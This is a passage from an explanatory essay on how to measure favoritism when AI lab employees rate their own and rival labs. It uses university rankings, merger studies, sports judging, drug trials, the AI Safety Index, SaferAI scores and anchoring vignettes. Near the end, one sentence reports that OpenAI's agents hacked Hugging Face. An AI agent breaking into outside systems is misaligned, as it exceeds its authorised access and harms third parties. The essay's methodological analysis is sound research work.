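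A rater's in-group can be larger than one university. In 2008 Berkeley's chancellor rated the University of Virginia, the University of Michigan and the University of North Carolina "strong". Within his own University of California system, he rated Santa Cruz and Riverside "strong" and every other listed campus "distinguished". He may have been right about all of them. But if he favored the whole system, a test only for special treatment of Berkeley would miss most of that favoritism, and his high marks for San Diego or Davis would look like a special liking for those campuses. Lab staff may have wider loyalties too. Someone at Anthropic who previously worked at Google DeepMind might favor both, and an engineer at Meta might favor any company that releases its models openly. A survey can check for this by asking people where they used to work and which other labs they feel close to.

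### Gaming the result, and barring people from rating their own

Inside Higher Ed found little of the outright gaming that the Clemson official had described. It reported that Robert Morse, who ran the rankings, later said only a minority of presidents gamed the survey or ignored how their forms were filled out, and pointed to the magazine's safeguards. Clemson objected strongly to the claim that it had rated every other program below average. Inside Higher Ed reported that Clemson released several forms by its president and provost with the other colleges' names removed. Readers can therefore count the low marks but can't tell whether they went to Clemson's closest competitors or to colleges that most people would rate poorly.

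Gaming and favoritism can produce identical ratings. A president who sincerely overrates his university and one who wants to raise its rank will both give it the top mark. Brower said he had no reason to cheat, because his form was one of hundreds and Wisconsin already ranked well. One form does make little difference at that scale, since an undeserved extra point raises an average of 200 ratings by only 0.005. But if the staffs of five labs rate every lab and count equally, an extra point from one staff raises its own lab's average by 0.2, which could easily decide which lab comes first. Publishing a league table based on a survey of lab staff would therefore give them a much stronger reason to cheat than Brower had.

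Organizations that publish rankings can deal with favoritism by excluding the ratings it might affect. The *Philosophical Gourmet Report*, which ranks philosophy departments on the opinions of philosophers, bars its evaluators from rating their own department. This makes sense for a guide meant to show how good the departments are, but it also excludes the only ratings in which the favoritism could show up. Someone who wants to measure favoritism has to collect people's ratings of their own organization and then keep them out of the estimate of its reputation.

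Excluding self-ratings doesn't make a ranking fair, either. In the example of three labs, the reputations corrected for leniency were 7 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. If the researcher drops each staff's rating of its own lab and averages the rest, A still gets 7, but B falls to 5.5 and C rises to 4.5. C gains because its own staff, the harshest graders, no longer rate it but still rate B. A ban on self-ratings also doesn't stop anyone from marking down a competitor, as the Clemson official said her bosses had done.

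### Two institutions that had to merge

When competing organizations merge, people have to work with a rival they have long compared themselves with. In *We are still better than them*, Gleibs, Noack and Mummendey (2010) followed students through the government-ordered merger of a university and a polytechnic, which took effect in January 2005. The university was the dominant partner, and the new institution kept the university's name. They surveyed students in the winter term of 2005 and again in April 2006, after the new departments had opened. Of the students surveyed, 211 answered both times, 119 from the university and 92 from the polytechnic.

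On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated nine statements about each institution, including "I like students of …" and one about defending its teaching against critics. Gleibs and colleagues subtracted each student's score for the other institution from the score for their own, giving a result between −6 and 6. The 211 students averaged 0.85 in the first survey, and favoritism had increased significantly by the second. However, these statements are about liking and loyalty, which a student can feel without holding false beliefs about either institution.

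The two groups of students did not differ in how far they rated their own institution above the other. This does not show that students at the stronger and weaker institutions were equally biased, because Brauer's objection to studies of only two groups applies. If both groups rated their own institution 0.85 points higher, and a neutral third group would have put the university half a point ahead, favoritism would be 0.35 points among the university's students and 1.35 among the polytechnic's.

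Because the researchers surveyed the same students over time, they could test whether identifying with an institution came before favoring it or after. Students who identified strongly with their old institution in the first survey had come to favor it more by the second, after the analysis accounted for how much they favored it at first. Students who favored their institution at the start also came to identify with it more. If lab employees behave the same way, a small initial preference could grow over the years as identification and favoritism reinforce each other, even if employees learn nothing new about the lab. It would therefore be worth recording how long each employee has worked there.

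Identification was still a poor substitute for measuring favoritism. Students' identification with the old institution and with the merged one, together with which institution they came from, explained 17% of the differences in favoritism between them in the first survey and 25% in the second. That left most of the differences unexplained, so asking lab staff how attached they feel to their employer wouldn't reveal how much they overrate it.

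Students with more friends and contacts at the other institution showed less favoritism in the second survey, while favoritism in the first survey did not predict how much contact they had later. In a further analysis, contact improved students' opinion of the other institution but did not change their opinion of their own. AI researchers often have former colleagues at other labs, which might make them less partial than the students. Such contact also makes it harder to interpret a shrinking gap between staff's ratings of their own lab and of other labs, because staff may still overrate their own lab by just as much while rating other labs more favorably.

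Students who answered only the first survey had shown less favoritism in it, averaging 0.23 against 0.85 for those who answered both. There were just over 50 of them, so including them would lower the first survey's average from 0.85 to about 0.7. If less partial staff at a lab were also less likely to keep answering, the researcher would overestimate favoritism among staff as a whole, probably by different amounts at different labs.

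Gleibs and colleagues chose students partly because a merger doesn't threaten their jobs, so identity could be studied separately from the fear of losing a job. Terry and Callan (1998), in *In-group bias in response to an organizational merger*, studied a closer parallel to AI labs, the employees of two merging hospitals of unequal status. Gleibs and colleagues cite this work for the idea that people in the weaker organization may protect their pride by claiming superiority in traits unrelated to status, while those in the stronger one may favor themselves to confirm their position. For example, staff at a small local hospital might concede that a famous teaching hospital has better specialists but insist that they themselves are friendlier.

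Staff at a lab with a weaker model might likewise admit that the model is weaker but claim that their lab is more careful, while staff at the leading lab might stress its technical strength. Gleibs and colleagues also point out, following the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner, that favoritism needs a comparison whose outcome people can dispute. Staff can dispute a comparison of safety cultures more easily than one of published test scores.

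### Judges who all watch the same performance

Sports offer something that the university and merger studies lacked, because all the judges on a panel see the same thing at the same time. The economist Eric Zitzewitz used this in a 2006 study of nationality bias in winter sports. The idea behind his analysis is close to the sum for labs:

*score from judge j for performance p = quality of p + leniency of j + national bias (only if the judge and the athlete share a country) + error*

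A judge's scores for foreign athletes show how lenient she is, and the other judges' scores show how good each performance was. Suppose four foreign judges each give a ski jump 17 points, and a judge from the jumper's own country gives it 18. If she usually scores foreign jumpers half a point higher than her colleagues do, leniency explains half a point of the difference and the other half point remains unexplained. A single jump proves little because judges disagree for many reasons, but if the same unexplained gap appears over hundreds of jumps, chance is no longer a good explanation.

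A judge may know a compatriot's usual form from competitions at home, but she has no private information about the jump itself. This largely rules out private knowledge as an explanation for favorable scores, which is much harder to do for labs. Researchers could recreate some of the conditions of a judging panel by having staff from every lab score the same published safety reports. This would show how fairly staff judge documents, but not practices that labs don't disclose.

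Basketball referees don't give scores, but they can show a similar bias. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (Colombe, Krumer and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Price and Wolfers, who found that NBA players received significantly more fouls when more of the referees were of a different race from them. Newspapers covered this finding widely in 2007, including on the front page of the New York Times. A later study by Pope, Price and Wolfers found that the bias disappeared after the coverage.

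Colombe and colleagues studied how the same publicity affected referees in the WNBA, the women's league, which has a strong public commitment to equality and had its own referees. In almost 13,000 fouls from 2004 to 2006, before the news coverage, they found no evidence of racial bias. In more than 17,000 fouls from 2007 to 2010, players received significantly fewer fouls when more of the referees were of a different race. The referees had apparently begun to overcorrect, perhaps because they feared looking prejudiced. The effect faded back to zero between 2011 and 2014.

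The comparison works because the league doesn't match referees to teams by race. Each of about 30 referees works some 20 regular-season games a year, and travel rules prevent the league from assigning them fully at random. Colombe and colleagues therefore checked whether teams with more Black players in the starting lineup tended to get different crews, and found no significant relationship in any of the 11 seasons. Engineers aren't assigned to OpenAI or Anthropic in this way, so a survey of current staff would have a selection problem even after correcting for leniency.

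Race is also a very different kind of membership from a job, and cricket offers a closer parallel. Colombe and colleagues describe a 2024 study of international matches by Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton. Umpires from the host country had been known to favor their own national team, so the sport replaced them with neutral umpires. When local umpires returned during the COVID-19 pandemic, they favored the visitors. Empty stadiums might explain why they stopped helping the home side, since there was no crowd to please, but not why they favored the visitors. A better explanation seems to be that they knew people suspected them of favoring their own team.

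Lab staff would also know that people suspect them of favoring their own lab. If a questionnaire is presented as a study of favoritism, or is sent just after newspapers have accused labs of flattering themselves, some employees may mark their own lab down to appear fair. An own-lab effect of zero could then come from unbiased staff or from biased staff who are compensating. The WNBA results suggest that such a reaction can last for years and then fade, so a researcher would do better to present the survey as a general study of lab practices and to repeat it. Asking about particular acts should also help, because an answer about whether the lab published its test results is harder to adjust than an overall mark out of ten.

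### Companies that test each other's products

Companies also rate their rivals by publishing tests of competing products. Drug companies, for example, sponsor trials that compare their own drug with a competitor's. Stephan Heres and colleagues examined such trials of antipsychotic drugs in their 2006 paper, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, and found that the results tended to favor the sponsor's drug.

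If all three trials measured the same thing, their results can't all be right, much as five labs can't each be the most careful. Suppose each result is the true difference between the two drugs plus an advantage that the sponsor's drug gets from sponsorship. Company A's trial finds its drug 4 points better than B's, B's trial finds its drug 3 points better than C's, and C's trial finds its drug 2 points better than A's. The true differences (A minus B, B minus C, and C minus A) must add up to zero, so all 9 points come from sponsorship or chance.

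Dividing the 9 points among the companies takes three more trials, in which each company tests its drug against the rival it hasn't yet faced. Suppose these give the following results:

| Sponsor | Rival drug | Sponsor's drug ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 |
| A | C | 5 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | C | 3 |
| C | A | 2 |
| C | B | 3 |

Adding the two trials between a pair of companies cancels the true difference and leaves the sum of their advantages. This gives 4 + 1 = 5 for A and B, 5 + 2 = 7 for A and C, and 3 + 3 = 6 for B and C. A's advantage is half of 5 + 7 − 6, or 3 points, and B's and C's are 2 and 4. Subtracting A's 3 points from the 4-point lead in its first trial shows that its drug is still better than B's, but by only 1 point. The same steps, applied to the staff ratings from the three imaginary labs, give the own-lab effects found earlier.

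The calculation assumes that all the trials use the same scale and that a sponsor gains equally against every rival. It also doesn't measure motive. A sponsor decides which patients to enroll, what doses to compare and which outcomes to measure, and each choice can help its own drug even if everyone records the results honestly. The company profits from a favorable result whether or not it believes its drug is better. The drug trials are therefore good evidence that organizations' tests favor their own products, but weak evidence about what their employees think.

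AI labs have tried something similar. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each company's researchers could examine a competitor's product more directly than most outside critics can. But as in the merger study, there were only two groups, so even identical tests would reveal only the sum of their favoritism.

In fact the two labs used different tests, so even the sum can't be calculated. A lab usually tests for the failures it worries about most, and it has probably already worked to remove them from its own models. Suppose one lab mostly tests whether a model will help with dangerous requests, and the other mostly tests whether it invents facts. Each lab's model might do better on its own maker's test even if both labs scored every answer fairly. Or one model might do better on both tests because it is better. When quality,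 the choice of test and favoritism all vary together, we can't tell how much each contributed to a difference in scores.

Both companies may also have been quite diplomatic, since each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, and more people review a company's official report than an anonymous questionnaire response. Polite reports would make the two labs look less biased than their staff are.

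To measure bias, an exchange would need at least three labs, each running the same tests on every lab's models, including its own. The labs would have to agree on the tests before seeing any results. If a test requires judging whether answers are harmful, people from each lab would have to score the same answers, as judges on a panel score the same jump. Even then, the exchange would measure only bias in how labs evaluate models, because model tests can't show whether employees overrate their company's security or its leaders' honesty.

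## The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings as outside yardsticks

To check whether rivals' ratings of a lab are wrong, a survey of lab employees needs external ratings from people who don't work for any of the labs. Two nonprofits publish scores that cover the five best-known labs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the grades that a panel of experts gave AI companies. SaferAI, based in France, scores companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks.

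### How the Index reaches its grades

The summer 2026 Index, published in July, is the fourth edition. It covers nine companies: the five labs, Mistral of France, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. One indicator is whether independent experts can test a model before its release, and another is how much of its whistleblowing policy a company makes public. Most of the evidence comes from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. The Institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

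Seven reviewers, including professors of machine learning and governance specialists such as Robert Trager of Oxford, then grade the companies. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise, and gives a company one letter grade per domain instead of one per indicator. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may care most about how a company tests for dangerous abilities, and another about whether outsiders checked the tests. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, counting an A+ as 4.3, an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, and then averages the six domains. Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the final score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

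The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. The summer 2026 edition gave it 2.28, a C, although one sentence in that report still calls it a C+. The grade changed because a C+ starts at 2.3, but the score fell by only 0.03. If one of a domain's four reviewers lowers a company from B to C, its overall score falls by about 0.04, so a change as small as OpenAI's means very little.

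The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but it prevents anyone else from seeing how much they agreed. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 points over Google DeepMind could mean that all the reviewers saw a small difference or that they were sharply divided. A harsh reviewer distorts the comparison less, because each reviewer grades every company in her domains.

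### How SaferAI scores a promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their models. Twelve companies did so, and SaferAI scored their frameworks on 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the scale, which runs from 0% if a framework doesn't mention a criterion to 100% if the company's measures are exemplary. Barely acknowledging a criterion earns 10%, partly addressing it 25% and moderately addressing it 50%. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons. A company earns less for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will".

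SaferAI scores labs on four parts of risk management: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Within each part, it gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. Each part counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic gets 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, in that order, which average about 34%.

One researcher first scored three of the parts and another scored governance, then two others checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI also publishes its reasons and its suggestions for improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. A reader who thinks governance counts for too much can recalculate SaferAI's ranking with different weights. This isn't possible within a domain of the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers don't grade the indicators separately.

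Year-to-year changes are harder to interpret. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta had risen from 14% to 22% in a year. But SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything the companies had published, including research papers, while the later ones covered only the frameworks, so some of Meta's rise may come from the new method. SaferAI had good reasons for the change, including that large companies publish more and that an old paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped.

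### How far the two ratings agree

Only five companies appear in both ratings, and they are the same five labs that a cross-rating survey would most likely cover.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| SaferAI | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |

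The summer Index and SaferAI put the labs in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta trade places. Spearman's rank correlation turns this into a number between 1, for identical orders, and −1, for opposite ones. If *d* is the difference between a lab's two ranks and *n* is the number of labs, then

*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]*

Google DeepMind and Meta each differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

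This correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only five labs. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those match the Index at least this well, so a random ranking would produce a correlation of 0.90 or more about 4% of the time. The result also depends on two one-point gaps in SaferAI's ratings, which put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. Switching only Meta and Google DeepMind would raise the correlation to 1.00, while switching only Anthropic and OpenAI would lower it to 0.80. Raising a company's score on a criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to its total, so three such decisions could close a one-point gap. SaferAI acknowledges that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp.

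The two ratings also cover different documents. SaferAI's 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, so it doesn't account for the substantially different version 3.0 that Anthropic released on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the early versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The Index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, and one of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

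SaferAI's scores match the winter 2025 Index less closely, even though that edition is closer in time to the frameworks SaferAI read. This suggests that the difference in dates is not the main source of disagreement. The winter edition put xAI fourth and Meta fifth, which lowers the correlation to 0.70, but only 0.07 points separated them, and swapping them would bring it back to 0.90. With five labs, neither figure reliably shows how closely the two ratings agree in general. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so a new survey should use that update instead of the scores in the table.

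### Why Google DeepMind and Meta trade places

Meta leads Google DeepMind by less than a percentage point in SaferAI's ratings, mostly because it scores higher on analyzing risks (27% to 21%). Meta is also slightly ahead on identifying risks (23% to 22%) and on governance (15% to 12%), but well behind on treating risks (20% to 27%). Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network without human help. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on vague wording, such as the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI quotes.

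The Index covers much more than safety frameworks, and most of the rest counts against Meta. Google DeepMind gets a C+ for risk assessment, a C for current harms and a B− for information sharing, while Meta gets a D+, a D− and a D+. Reviewers also raised two issues that a rater who reads only safety frameworks would miss. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety at Meta, and reviewers criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticizing the company.

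When the Index's reviewers grade frameworks alone, they nearly agree with SaferAI. They give Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, and like SaferAI, they praise Meta's "strong threat modeling". In winter 2025 those grades were C+ and D+, a full letter apart, and both companies have updated their frameworks since. So the two raters disagree mostly about what to include, and only slightly about the documents they both assess.

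AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, provides a third set of ratings. It gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, which supports the Index's order by a wide margin. Like the Index, it considers more than frameworks. However, Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025. The two ratings also aren't fully independent on research, because the Index uses AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research as evidence in the existential safety domain.

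### Raters who read the same documents

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings share some evidence, so agreement between them is much less convincing than it would be if their evidence were separate. The Index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators, and SaferAI also shared its evidence with the Institute, although the Index's reviewers did all the grading. If SaferAI overlooked a commitment in xAI's framework, the mistake could lower xAI's score in both ratings.

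This overlap probably doesn't explain why the two ratings agree, since safety frameworks are only one of six domains. If we leave that domain out and average the letter grades in the rest, the five labs stay in the same order. But the other domains also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful.

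SaferAI also relies on companies' own statements, and warns that it may underrate a company that does good work but writes little about it, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. SaferAI also checks only whether a framework includes a safeguard, not whether the safeguard is any good, so a company can score well for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

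Suppose two labs have equally good safety practices, but one publishes three times as much about them. The Index, SaferAI and any other rater that relies on public documents may all rate that lab higher. Employees of the other lab who rate the two as equal will then seem to favor their own, no matter how many of these ratings a researcher consults.

### Why the level of a score says little

Suppose Anthropic's employees rate their lab 7 out of 10. SaferAI's rating of 34% is 3.4 on that scale, so the employees would seem to overrate their lab by 3.6 points. But the Index's score of 2.66 out of 4.3 is about 6.2, so by that measure they would seem to overrate it by only 0.8.

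SaferAI's scores are low because it deliberately set a demanding standard. It adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. No company scores above 50% on any of the four parts, and even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get only 54%. The Index's reviewers also grade strictly. Their highest grade for any company in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing.

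The order of the labs and the gaps between them are more useful than the scores themselves, because a strict standard lowers every lab's score. Both ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI above the other three, with xAI last, but the gaps differ. In the Index, Google DeepMind is much closer to OpenAI than to Meta, but in SaferAI's ratings it is 13 points behind OpenAI and almost level with Meta. A finding that Google DeepMind's staff place their lab too close to OpenAI could therefore depend entirely on which rating the researcher chose.

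### The outsiders' own commitments

Outside raters don't have an employer among the labs to defend, but they do have causes to promote. *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* describes the Future of Life Institute as a nonprofit that campaigns for safer use of cutting-edge technology, and attributes its independence to an unconditional donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin. Some of the reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organization that advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the Future of Life Institute that the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans was "scandalous".

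The evidence may well justify such views, and a reviewer alarmed by the whole industry can still compare two labs fairly. If alarm affects the grades, it will probably lower all of them, which is another reason not to rely on their absolute level.

Two of the Index's ten indicators for information sharing could also affect the labs' scores, though probably not their order. One gives companies credit for answering the Institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. An employee could oppose the ban and still be right that her lab is careful. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, a company that went from an F to an A+ on both would gain about 0.14 points overall, less than the smallest gap between neighboring labs among the five, which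 is 0.27.

Answering the survey can also help a company in other domains, because the reviewers use its answers as evidence. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not in 2026. Its grade for information sharing fell from a C to a D, although the missing answers may not be the only reason.

Reviewers may also apply the same standard unevenly. Military use of AI became an indicator in summer 2026. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but that reviewers explicitly weighed the reversal only for Anthropic. If they overlooked it at the other labs, the Index scores Anthropic a little too low relative to its rivals, which makes Anthropic's employees seem slightly more biased than they are.

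SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It discloses that it helped write the safety framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which it then ranked third of the 12, with 24%. G42 scored 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic. SaferAI may have favored a document it helped write, or the framework may meet the criteria better because people who knew them worked on it. Someone with no connection to G42 could settle this by scoring the framework on the same criteria. The conflict doesn't affect the order of the five labs, since G42 is not one of them.

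### Safeguards and a complaint

Both organizations take precautions against bias. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. It asks them to grade companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. It also gives them a summary of Chinese law, because Chinese companies may follow regulations where American ones publish voluntary policies. In its company survey, it asks about financial and other ties between a company and the outsiders who test its models. SaferAI's main safeguard is publishing its reasoning, so that a company that disagrees with a score can identify the passage it disputes.

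Mistral, which came last in the Index, told the news agency AFP that the Institute's method doesn't suit Mistral's approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that the Institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

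Mistral's complaint has some merit. One indicator is whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once they have their own copy. A rater who cares about misuse has good reason to score open models lower for this, while an engineer who values openness may think its benefits outweigh the risk. Staff at Mistral and the Index's reviewers could therefore disagree about Mistral's score without favoritism on either side.

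Other evidence suggests that the Index's method is not the only reason for poor results. In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a tracker of how leading models behave when they carry out tasks on their own. Open models did worst there too. But the tracker rates models rather than labs, and a lab can release a well-behaved model while neglecting its own security.

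### Which survey questions the scores can check

A researcher should compare the answers to each survey question with the part of a rating that covers the same subject, but some subjects have no usable outside score.

| Survey question about a lab | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| How good is its published safety framework? | Yes (safety frameworks domain) | Yes |
| How well does it test models before release? | Partly (risk assessment domain) | Only what it promises |
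| How open is it with the public? | Yes (information sharing domain) | Only what it promises |
| How well does it protect its models from theft? | No | Only what it promises |
| Are its leaders honest with their own staff? | No | No |
| Does it take precautions when a deadline is close? | Only indirectly | Only what it promises |

The Index's grade for risk assessment is only a partial check on testing, because a lab may run tests that it never publishes. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because they rarely disclose it. It also says that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. Its closest measure of culture is an indicator of whether employees feel able to report concerns, which draws on leaders' behavior and past incidents. But a lack of reported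 incidents could mean either that a lab's culture is healthy or that its staff are afraid to speak up.

Outside scores are therefore most useful for checking staff's views of published policies and least useful for security and culture, where insiders' ratings would be most valuable.

If a researcher asks a single overall question, such as how carefully a lab handles risk, the Index's overall score is a better comparison than SaferAI's because it covers more of what people are likely to have in mind. The question should still not be about products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Anthropic's 2.66 and xAI's 0.65, for example, were not designed to test an employee's belief that Claude is safer than Grok.

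The timing of the survey also matters. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after the Index's June 3 cutoff, so its reviewers couldn't take the incident into account, but employees answering a survey in the autumn would know about it. If employees at rival labs then rated OpenAI lower than the Index did, the reason might be this newer information rather than favoritism. Asking people to rate the labs as they were in early June would help only a little, because few can set aside what they have learned since. It would be better to send the survey in the same week that the reviewers receive their evidence.

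## Checking insiders' ratings against an outside score

Unlike rivals' ratings, an outside score can reveal a mistake that all the rivals make about a lab, but only if it measures the same thing as the staff's ratings on the same scale. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings have their own scales and strict standards, so a researcher can't simply subtract them from the staff's average.

### Putting two scales side by side

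Researchers often deal with different scales by standardizing the scores. They subtract the average from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average. Each lab's new score is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average lab. Standardizing the two outside ratings of the five labs gives the following:

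| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.32 | −0.65 | −1.58 |
| SaferAI | 1.26 | 1.12 | −0.66 | −0.52 | −1.20 |

This removes differences in how strict each rater is overall and how widely each one spreads its scores. After the adjustment, Anthropic's 2.66 and its 34% are almost equal. Google DeepMind's scores still differ by about one standard deviation, so strictness and spread don't explain the disagreement about it.

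Standardizing also removes any favoritism that all the staffs share. If all five overrate their own lab by 2 points, the average of their self-ratings rises by 2 points, and subtracting that average removes the error. Standardized scores can show that one staff overrates its lab more than the others do, but not that all five overrate their labs. The scores are also unstable with so few labs. If we leave xAI out of the Index, Google DeepMind drops from 0.32 above the average to 0.12 below it, even though the reviewers' ratings of it stay the same.

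It would be better if the outside experts answered the survey's own questions on its 0 to 10 scale. Both groups' answers would then be in the same units, though one group might still rate more strictly than the other.

### Made-up labs as a common yardstick

Political scientists and health researchers have the same problem when they compare countries. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on illness in India. The state of Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longest lives, but its people report the most illness. People in Bihar, which has poor medical care and short lives, report the least. A ranking of the states' health based on these reports would be almost backwards. Something similar could happen with labs if employees at a careful lab have learned to notice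 problems that employees at a careless one overlook.

King and colleagues' solution is to have everyone also rate the same imaginary people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. One set is about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. Everyone in the set lacks clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks sure to win. Moses can't vote, and feels that nobody in the government cares. Respondents rate their own influence, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and then rate Alison, Moses and three others on the same scale. Because everyone reads about the same Moses, differences in how they rate him show differences in how they use the scale.

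In 2002 the researchers tried this on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair, and nothing like that had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did. Adjusting the answers using the vignettes reversed this result, because 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

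The same method could compare a lab's staff with outside experts. Suppose both groups rate one real lab and two made-up ones:

| | Lab's staff | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up lab with strong precautions | 9 | 8 |
| Made-up lab with weak precautions | 3 | 2 |
| The real lab | 8 | 5 |

King and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of their model, a rater's real opinion is

*position = (rating of the real lab − rating of the weak lab) / (rating of the strong lab − rating of the weak lab)*

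The staff put their lab 83% of the way from the weak made-up lab to the strong one, while the experts put it halfway. The staff rated the made-up labs 3 and 9, so halfway on their scale is 6. They gave their own lab an 8, so 2 points of the original 3-point gap remain, and the other point came from the staff's leniency. If the experts had instead given the strong made-up lab a 6 and the weak one a 1, they would have placed the real lab 80% of the way up, which is 7.8 on the staff's scale, and almost the whole gap would have come from different standards.

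When a survey offers only a few labeled answers, King and colleagues suggest a cruder method that avoids arithmetic on the labels. The researcher records only whether the respondent rates the real case below, level with, between or above the imaginary ones. Three imaginary labs would give seven possible positions, from below the weakest to above the strongest.

One of the correction's two assumptions, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the imaginary cases. Staff who are biased toward their lab would violate it by holding their own lab to an easier standard than a made-up one. In most surveys this would be a flaw, but here it is what the researcher wants to detect. The comparison removes leniency toward all labs, leaving the extra leniency that staff show toward their own.

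The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everybody understands each imaginary case the same way. Violating it is the greater danger for a survey of labs. If a description mentions that the lab lets outside experts test its models, an employee who has watched such testing may picture a rushed week, while an outsider pictures several months. The description should therefore include the length of the testing. The imaginary lab also mustn't resemble a real one too closely. Staff at Meta would probably recognize their employer in a made-up company that releases its models openly, and might defend it or feel insulted by the description.

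Real labs would be less reliable than made-up ones for working out how each rater uses the scale. King and colleagues describe how Aldrich and McKelvey earlier used voters' opinions of real election candidates for this purpose. They note that the method could fail if a candidate succeeded in presenting a different image to different voters. Labs also work on their public image, and hostility between rivals would further distort the ratings.

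King and colleagues recommend asking people about themselves first and then showing them the vignettes in random order. To save money, a large survey can show each vignette to only some respondents and use a statistical model to correct everyone's answers. A survey of five labs would have too few respondents at each lab to do this, so it should show every made-up lab to everyone, including the outside experts.

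### Splitting the own-lab effect

Once both groups use the same scale, an outside score can show how much of an own-lab effect comes from staff overrating their lab and how much from rivals underrating it. In the example of three labs, the staffs' average ratings gave own-lab effects of 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. Suppose outside experts give the labs 7, 6 and 6. Subtracting these scores from the ratings leaves the following:

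| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Staff of B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Staff of C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

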